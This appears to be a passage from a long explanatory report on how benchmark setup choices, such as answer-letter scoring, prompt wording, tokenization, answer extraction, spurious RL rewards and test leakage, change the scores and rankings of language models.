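- The leaderboard's program, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. It was therefore a mixture of the lettered and cloze formats.

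| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original program but trailed it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's, which scored the full text of the answer. That is a setup advantage of 11.7 points, enough to put Falcon-40B first among these eight models on MMLU. Falcon-40B also overtook LLaMA-30B, and Falcon-7B overtook LLaMA-7B. The two programs that scored only the letter agreed to within 2.4 points on every model. The three weakest models scored close to chance under both, but gained about seven to ten points under EleutherAI's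 program.

The scoring rule may not explain the whole reversal. Users on Hugging Face's forum also discussed a fault in how EleutherAI's program split text into tokens, which put the LLaMA models at a disadvantage. EleutherAI's volunteers soon rewrote the program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard with it. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models.

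Neither letter-only rule is obviously fairer. Hugging Face considered choosing the program that gave the highest average score, which it believed was the original, although HELM's average over these eight models is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). The original program also helps weak models, since it gives a point for ranking the right letter above the other three even if the model would have written an unrelated word. It needs the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. By 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) compared the major companies' models by the letters they wrote, using the same prompts for all of them except Anthropic's Claude.

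### Practice with the format

Some models handle letters better because of the data, objectives and procedure used to train them. Robinson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Codex, a model with the same architecture that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best cloze scoring and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% and 83.0%. Codex's lead was therefore 8.2 points with cloze scoring and 41.6 points with letters.

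Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches a model to connect names with the things they stand for. Training on code can't be enough by itself, because a smaller model, GPT-2, was about as inconsistent afterwards as before.

The skill can also appear partway through a single training run. Gu and colleagues found that one OLMo model's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already well above chance. The lettered score later overtook the cloze score. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar order in another run, where the model became competent at filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000.

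*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured how much this kind of practice, as distinct from leaked answers, affects comparisons between models. From late 2023, several developers mixed instructions or question-and-answer material into pretraining, a model's initial training, or chose the training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

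The researchers took 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. To compare older and newer models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted this equation:

> accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

*C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

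They then gave every model the same additional training (fine-tuning), using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. The average model moved 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places.

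Equal scores after fine-tuning could have several causes, so the researchers also created the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones, and this lead disappeared once both groups received the same further training.

Their most telling experiment changed only the format. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in the usual cloze format, but had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions with answer letters. Their lead on MMLU disappeared in the cloze format. If newer models had simply memorised MMLU questions, a change of format should not have given them a similar lead on two other tests. The MMLU result therefore looks like a setup advantage from practice with letters, which is incidental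 to a test of knowledge.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of worked problems probably teach some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K. If newer models led because they had learned more mathematics, training the older ones on these problems would also close the gap, and the original lead would have reflected the ability that GSM8K is meant to measure. Newer models can also be an improvement even if they only match older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar computation to train but costs far more to run.

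### The same training for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal preparation to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. If there were no ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

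Zhang and colleagues' best evidence that fine-tuning does more than make models artificially alike comes from ordinary text. They ranked the base models by how well they predicted recent articles before any fine-tuning, and this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78). For models already trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to this agreement, since the researchers excluded six for problems during fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

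Zhang and colleagues call the ranking after training a ranking of "potential". It is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model anyway, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the ordinary ranking, which measures performance without the extra training. The method is also expensive, many benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

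Another difficulty is that scores can depend on the choice of training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics collections. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

One proposed method needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example, then on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Although this means practising on the test itself, models did almost as well on questions held back from the practice. Changing the example altered the MATH500 score by less than a point.

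Specially trained reasoning models had led their base model by an average of 27 points, but with this method the lead almost disappeared. The original lead was based largely on figures from the models' own papers, so differences in setup may account for some of it. The models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their advantage.

Equal preparation could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical study from 2026, treats benchmarking as a game between developers who can train for the test. Under current practice the game has no stable outcome, meaning that some developer could always gain by changing its training. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

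### Prompt wording and newer models

Researchers disagree about how much the wording and layout of a prompt still matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls sensitivity to prompts well documented and cites work in which paraphrasing prompts changed the ranking of models. Some of its evidence is old, such as a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the problem comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities it gave the options, its score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When the models instead wrote out their answers and a second language model, the judge model, decided whether they were right, Gemma 2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation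 of half a percentage point. Among the four openly available models, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The improvement was smaller on the difficult GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. When people checked one model's answers on this test, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts. An average score can therefore stay steady while many individual answers change. A judge model is not essential, because rankings were about equally stable without one on a mathematics test whose scoring program recognised equivalent expressions.

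Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of sensitivity in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, and tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, and any of the three could rank first depending on the character chosen. A Llama model nearly nine times larger was no more robust. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with a question mark, though its average of 69% suggests that most characters lowered its score only a little. All of these models answer without reasoning at length first.

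The evidence for models that reason at length is limited but more reassuring. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at its high reasoning setting and found that changing the prompt and temperature made no significant difference. It concludes that prompts usually matter little for such models on simple benchmarks, but can matter a great deal for agents. The test was too small to rule out a real effect of a few points. It also covered only one model, so it could not show whether a prompt that makes no difference to gpt-oss would help or hurt a competitor. Parupudi's 2026 comparison covered several models, and switching from letters to digits changed which one came first.

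## Tokenization: spaces, digits and scores per token

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. Developers choose the tokenizer before training and can rarely change it afterwards, so it is part of the system being tested rather than the test setup. But two tokenizers may split the same prompt differently, and a prompt, a scoring rule or a set of questions can suit one tokenizer better than another.

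Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes (units of computer storage that each hold one English letter). It finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a large sample of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several.

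Tokenizers can split the same text very differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens. One tokenizer may have a single token for "dogs", while another builds the word from "dog" and "s". GPT-4's tokenizer splits 1337 into "133" and "7", while others split it into four single digits.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

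Researchers often test how well a model predicts a text that was not in its training data. The loss on each token is −ln of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. These losses add up to −ln of the probability of the whole text, so a lower total means a better prediction. A common score, perplexity, averages the loss over tokens:

> perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

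A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. In an invented example, models A and B have the same total loss on a text of 4.5 million bytes, but B's tokenizer cuts the text into more tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.5 million nats | 2.5 million nats |
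| Number of tokens | 1.0 million | 1.25 million |
| Loss per token | 2.5 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Perplexity | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both models give the text the same probability, so they predict it equally well. B has a much lower perplexity only because its loss is divided by a larger number of tokens. If B's total loss were 2.6 million nats, it would predict the text less well than A, but its perplexity would be 8.0, still lower than A's.

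The last row of the table uses a count that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

> bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The text has 4.5 million bytes with either tokenizer, so A and B now tie. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of text prediction, calls for a single vocabulary wherever possible and uses bits per byte as a compromise elsewhere. A single vocabulary is the stricter remedy, but it works only for models that researchers train themselves. EleutherAI's testing program reports bits per byte as well as perplexity per byte and per word, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

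Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is true in only one sense. Two models that give every text the same probability always get the same score, but two models that have learned nothing may not. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its score is:

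> bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second. On English web text, the product was lowest at about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, which is more than either model's entire score in the example above. This is because byte-pair encoding builds tokens from common strings, so even randomly chosen tokens tend to produce common text.

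Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can meet three conditions at once: identical predictions get the same result, all untrained models tie, and only the true probabilities get the best result. The head start is a legitimate part of the result when someone wants to know which complete system predicts a text better, but it is misleading when researchers credit the whole difference to a new network design.

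Lower bits per byte also does not necessarily mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. If better prediction went with better test scores, the correlation between bits per byte and scores would be strongly negative. It was 0.02 on a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 on two coding tests and −0.30 on GSM8K. Scores varied only slightly more between tokenizers than between repeated runs, which would weaken any correlation. However, the grammar test had the least noise and still showed the weakest correlation.

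The ranking of tokenizers also depends on the language tested. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports on 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In every language, changing the tokenizer altered bits per byte more than changing the random seed did. But the average Kendall's tau between two languages' rankings was 0.42, which means that, if there were no ties, an average of about 71% of tokenizer pairs were in the same order in both languages.

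### The space before the answer letter

In the lettered format, the prompt usually ends with "Answer:". Most tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front of it. A tester can therefore end the prompt with a space and look up the probability of the letter alone, or end it at the colon and look up the probability of the letter with a space in front. The text is the same either way, and researchers use both methods.

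*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 openly available models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points and were statistically significant for 13 of the models.

| Model | Separate space | Joined space | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.31 |
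| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 1.70 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first of the 15 models when the space was tokenized separately, and Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first when it was joined. The two versions of Gemma 3 4B also swapped places. The change in setup shifted the gap between the top two by only about 1 point, and their leads of 0.38 and 0.64 points are small given a standard error of about 0.3 on each score. The study tested whether each model's gain was significant, but not whether the difference between the leading models was.

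The effect was much larger on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Joining the space raised Qwen 2.5 72B from 63.3% to 75.0%, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct only from 73.6% to 75.8%. Llama's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 0.8, a setup advantage of 9.5 points without a rank reversal. (The paper's text places Qwen's gain on a different test, HellaSwag, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA.)

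The likely reason is that a tokenizer normally splits "Answer: D" into "Answer", the colon, and a "D" joined to the space before it. That sequence therefore appears in training data far more often than a separate space followed by a plain letter. The scores don't support using the plain letter, although there is a reasonable argument for it, since it is the token that appears in the list of options. With numbers as the option labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% by both methods, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

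This flaw is in the scoring, not the model. Someone reading the model's written answer would not notice it, and testers can avoid it just by ending the prompt at the colon. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the gain fell to half a point and was no longer significant.

### Digits grouped from the left

A wrong sum is a different matter, because the person who asked for it gets a wrong answer. The best-known evidence that tokenizers cause such errors comes from OpenAI's models of 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of up to three digits, and their tokenizer cut longer numbers into groups of three from the left. People group digits from the right. Adding commas forces the tokenizer to do the same:

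| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 , 302 , 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 , 529 , 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 , 831 , 536 |

Without commas, the middle group counts tens in the two numbers but hundreds in their sum. With commas, it counts thousands in all three.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the models on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well for GPT-3.5, so familiarity with commas was not the main reason for the improvement. Adding tokens without changing how the digits were grouped did not help. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% right without commas, and in nearly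 all its errors the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

Singh and Strouse tested only OpenAI's models, so they did not measure whether the setup favoured one company's models over another's. Llama 2 and Mistral used one token per digit, so they had no digit groups to misalign, and a test without commas could plausibly have favoured them.

Later models still have this problem to some extent. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. A test that used only 30-, 60- and 90-digit numbers would therefore overstate its accuracy at addition. Single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, because the models that used them misaligned numbers more often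 overall. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors.

Adding commas as a remedy also favours some models over others. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that commas still helped some models, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on formatted numbers.

The tokenizer also affects what a model learns. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits at once, while a model that writes one digit at a time gets separate feedback on each. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models on three-digit addition and varied the tokens for the question and the answer independently. Models that wrote single digits learned faster and more reliably, however they read the question. But the best models reached about 99% accuracy in three of the four combinations, including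 one with whole-number answers. The best models that used whole numbers for both question and answer reached 85%.

Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenizers handled numbers, and 83 compared models that tokenized numbers differently without saying so. How much this distorted their results is unknown. It may not matter for simple sums, since the four models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) scored at least 98.5% with either kind of token. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, the same three researchers found that every model they tested had difficulty adding several numbers at once, whatever its tokenizer.

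The choice of number test can decide which model looks best. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 trailed its competitors on a test of bare number problems but led on arithmetic set in ordinary text. The study suggests that tokenizers explain some of the models' differing strengths, but it does not isolate the tokenizers' effect.

### Weaknesses that remain under fair scoring

Some tokenizers impose limits on a model that careful scoring can't correct. Google's T5 tokenizer, for example, could not represent curly braces, which made T5 models poorly suited to many programming languages.

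Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. They took easy questions that most of the models answered correctly and added typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and other changes that people make in practice. On average, accuracy fell by 17% of its original level with TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer, and by 27% with Tekken, the least robust. Making the model larger had little effect on these drops.

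TokenMonster's model was robust to altered questions but did worse on the unaltered ones. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones, so its model lost only 11% of its accuracy on questions containing them, compared with an average of 53%, but it cannot reproduce such characters in its answers. Points lost to a misspelling are incidental on a test of factual knowledge, but they reflect a real weakness when the test measures how well a model serves the public.

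Even this controlled comparison required a choice that could favour some tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Using equal amounts of text would have meant different numbers of training steps. When they retrained four models that way, scores on the unaltered questions changed, but the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

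## Mathematics tests: reading the answer, and results that held only for Qwen models

In most mathematics benchmarks, the model writes out a solution instead of choosing from options, and a program must find the final answer in the text and check it. This avoids the difficulties with answer letters, but a model can solve a problem correctly and still get no point because the program cannot read its answer.

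### How a program reads an answer

The program usually works in three steps. A search pattern finds the final answer, a parser converts it from text into a mathematical object, and a checker compares that object with the reference answer. Many models put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and many patterns look for that command.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a different pattern for its test of 1,324 difficult problems. The five worked examples in the prompt ended with the words "Final answer is", the answer itself and "I hope it is correct", and the program searched for this wording. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists the kinds of correct answer that got no credit. In an invented problem whose answer is a probability of 1/4, a model could lose the point at any of the three steps:

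| Step | End of the solution | Why it gets no point |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The probability is `\boxed{1/4}`. | The pattern finds no "Final answer is" |
| Convert | Final answer is 25%. I hope it is correct. | The parser cannot read the percent sign |
| Compare | Final answer is p = 1/4. I hope it is correct. | The checker does not match an equation with a number |

A model scores the point only if it writes a plain "1/4" in the expected sentence. This favours models that learned this format in training, or that readily copy it from the examples, over models trained to box their answers, even if both solve the same problems.

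In July 2024 a forum user, invalid-access, pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a large model, had scored only 2.72 on this test. Hugging Face did not correct the scores until February 2025, when it switched to Math-Verify, a program that recognises many more ways of presenting an answer, and rescored 3,751 models.

The average model was credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and nearly all the models just below them were derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined this test with others, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

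A model's score can still depend on which program is used to test it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared two models' scores under two popular testing programs, which differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one model scored 26.6% with both programs, while the other scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That difference may be partly chance, since the examination has only 30 questions and the scores are averages of three runs.

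### Rewards that carry no information

Programs that read answers also help to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the answers marked correct more probable. Researchers judge a new version of this method by how much it raises a model's benchmark scores. Many have run these tests mainly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are free to download and good at mathematics.

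Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) showed how misleading this can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, some of them useless or wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own earlier answers | +27.1 |
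| The correct answer, with only one training problem | +26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Whether the rewards were correct mattered more for other model families, which anyone who tested only this model might miss. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. Shao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained from informative rewards but lost 6.4 points with random ones. They also tried two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority and one that uses a single training problem. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

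It is surprising that random rewards can have any consistent effect. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem:

> advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 answers get a random reward, those 8 have an advantage of +1 and the rest have −1. Training makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. A good answer is equally likely to be in either group, so the effects should cancel out over time.

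Shao and colleagues trace the gain to *clipping*, a safeguard that stops the model from changing too much on one batch of answers. In their experiments, it took effect once a token's probability had moved by more than 20% of its starting value. They derive that, with random rewards, the average push on a token is zero within these limits, upward below the lower limit and downward above the upper one. As a result, the model does more of what it already did most. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it is only pushed upward. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed downward as soon as it passes 0.024.

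When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while a standard algorithm did not.

### Useful habits or leaked problems

Strengthening a model's habits raises its score only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its solutions.

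Shao and colleagues then made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Code cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers only if the solution contained no Python, the MATH500 score rose as much as it had without that condition. According to the *Spurious Rewards* slides, a few of these "wrong" answers were variants of the right answer that the program reading the answers had failed to match.

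Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, have a less flattering explanation, which is that Qwen's training data contained the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH500: correct answer to the unfinished problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
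| LiveMathBench (May 2025): rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5 could complete more than half of the problems word for word, so it had very likely seen them before. It did not show this ability on LiveMathBench, whose problems were published after the model was released.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in its training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random ones made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that Qwen's mathematical ability does not explain why it benefits from random rewards. But the arithmetic test differed from MATH500 in other ways. Its answers were often long decimals, and close answers earned partial credit, so a habit that helps with competition problems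 might not help there.

The results of Shao and colleagues are also consistent with test questions having leaked into the training data. On the 2024 AIME, random, wrong-answer and box rewards each raised the score by about 10 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

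The two explanations are compatible. If clipping strengthens whatever is already probable, it could strengthen a memorised answer as easily as a habit of writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the *Spurious Rewards* team, suggests an explanation between the two, that Qwen may have been trained on the test's problems with different numbers. Shao and colleagues did find that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers but stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story.

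The evidence for a leak is strong, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the leak and how much from habits that happen to suit MATH500.

Later work has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models and concludes that leaks cannot be the only cause. It also disputes the role of clipping, which by its analysis provides no useful training signal in itself and only makes the model's answers less varied, not necessarily better. However, QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen, and the study relied mainly on MATH500, so the Llama result is more informative.

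*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers inside the models that switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its evidence for memorisation is weaker than it appears, because it assumes that questions a model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, which is part of what it sets out to show. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues link the conflicting conclusions in this field to how well a model already suits the task.

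Shao and colleagues give advice that doesn't depend on any of these explanations. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a new training method on several model families and including a random or otherwise useless reward as a control. If the useless reward improves a model almost as much as the new method does, the gain on that model is poor evidence for the method.

### Starting scores that were too low

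A training method also looks better if the untrained model's score is too low. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with Alibaba's own figures or with results from standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had in a better test.

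Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, started at 49.4% on MATH500 in *Spurious Rewards* but scored 64.3% in the standardised test. A short Graphcore Research review, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, subtracts this difference from the paper's gains. It roughly estimates that 15 points remain from rewarding correct answers, 10 from rewarding wrong answers, 5 from random rewards and none from rewarding boxed answers.

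This subtraction is only a guide, because nobody had rerun the trained models with the better test setup. That setup might have raised their scores too, in which case more of the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because the training has not been shown to improve reasoning if a better prompt or a better answer-reading program can produce the same improvement.

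Other experiments show that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Those models had never been trained to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already reached without the template.

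Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained as assistants scored lower without the template, so using one template rule for all models favours one kind over the other. The training may therefore partly teach models the test's format, much as with answer letters.

Hochlehnert and colleagues went further than comparing published numbers. They reran existing models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same software and type of hardware, and chose suitable settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. Some of the results were:

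| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

R1-Distill is a small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The Open-RS paper had reported that reinforcement learning improved it by 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the rerun found no significant improvement. Of the methods applied to this model, only DeepScaleR's produced robust gains across the benchmarks. Variation between runs could produce a false gain. On the small tests, the standard deviation between single runs ranged from 5 to 15 points, and moving the same model to different hardware changed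 its AIME score by up to 8 points.

More of the gain remained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR and Oat-Zero added 12 and 15 points on MATH500, and about 10 and 7 on the 2024 AIME, but neither clearly improved on the 2025 AIME. Either a leak or training methods that researchers had tuned to the older test would produce this pattern. Memorised problems probably do not account for all the gains, however. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of hardly any problems when given the first 60%, yet both methods roughly doubled its score from 17.3%.

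The ranking of training methods also changed. Alibaba's own assistant version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH500, ahead of both. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions from stronger models improved more consistently than most models trained with reinforcement learning, including on the 2025 AIME.

### Solutions cut off before the answer

Testers also limit the number of tokens a model may write, because long solutions are slow and expensive to generate. If a model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the reading program finds no answer and gives no point.

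An early case concerns WizardMath, a family of mathematics models. In 2023 a user reported in *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard* that these models scored between 2% and 12% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, although their developers had reported 64% for the 13B version and 81% for the 70B version. The user found that some of the failed answers broke off before the end, but how much of the gap this caused is unknown.

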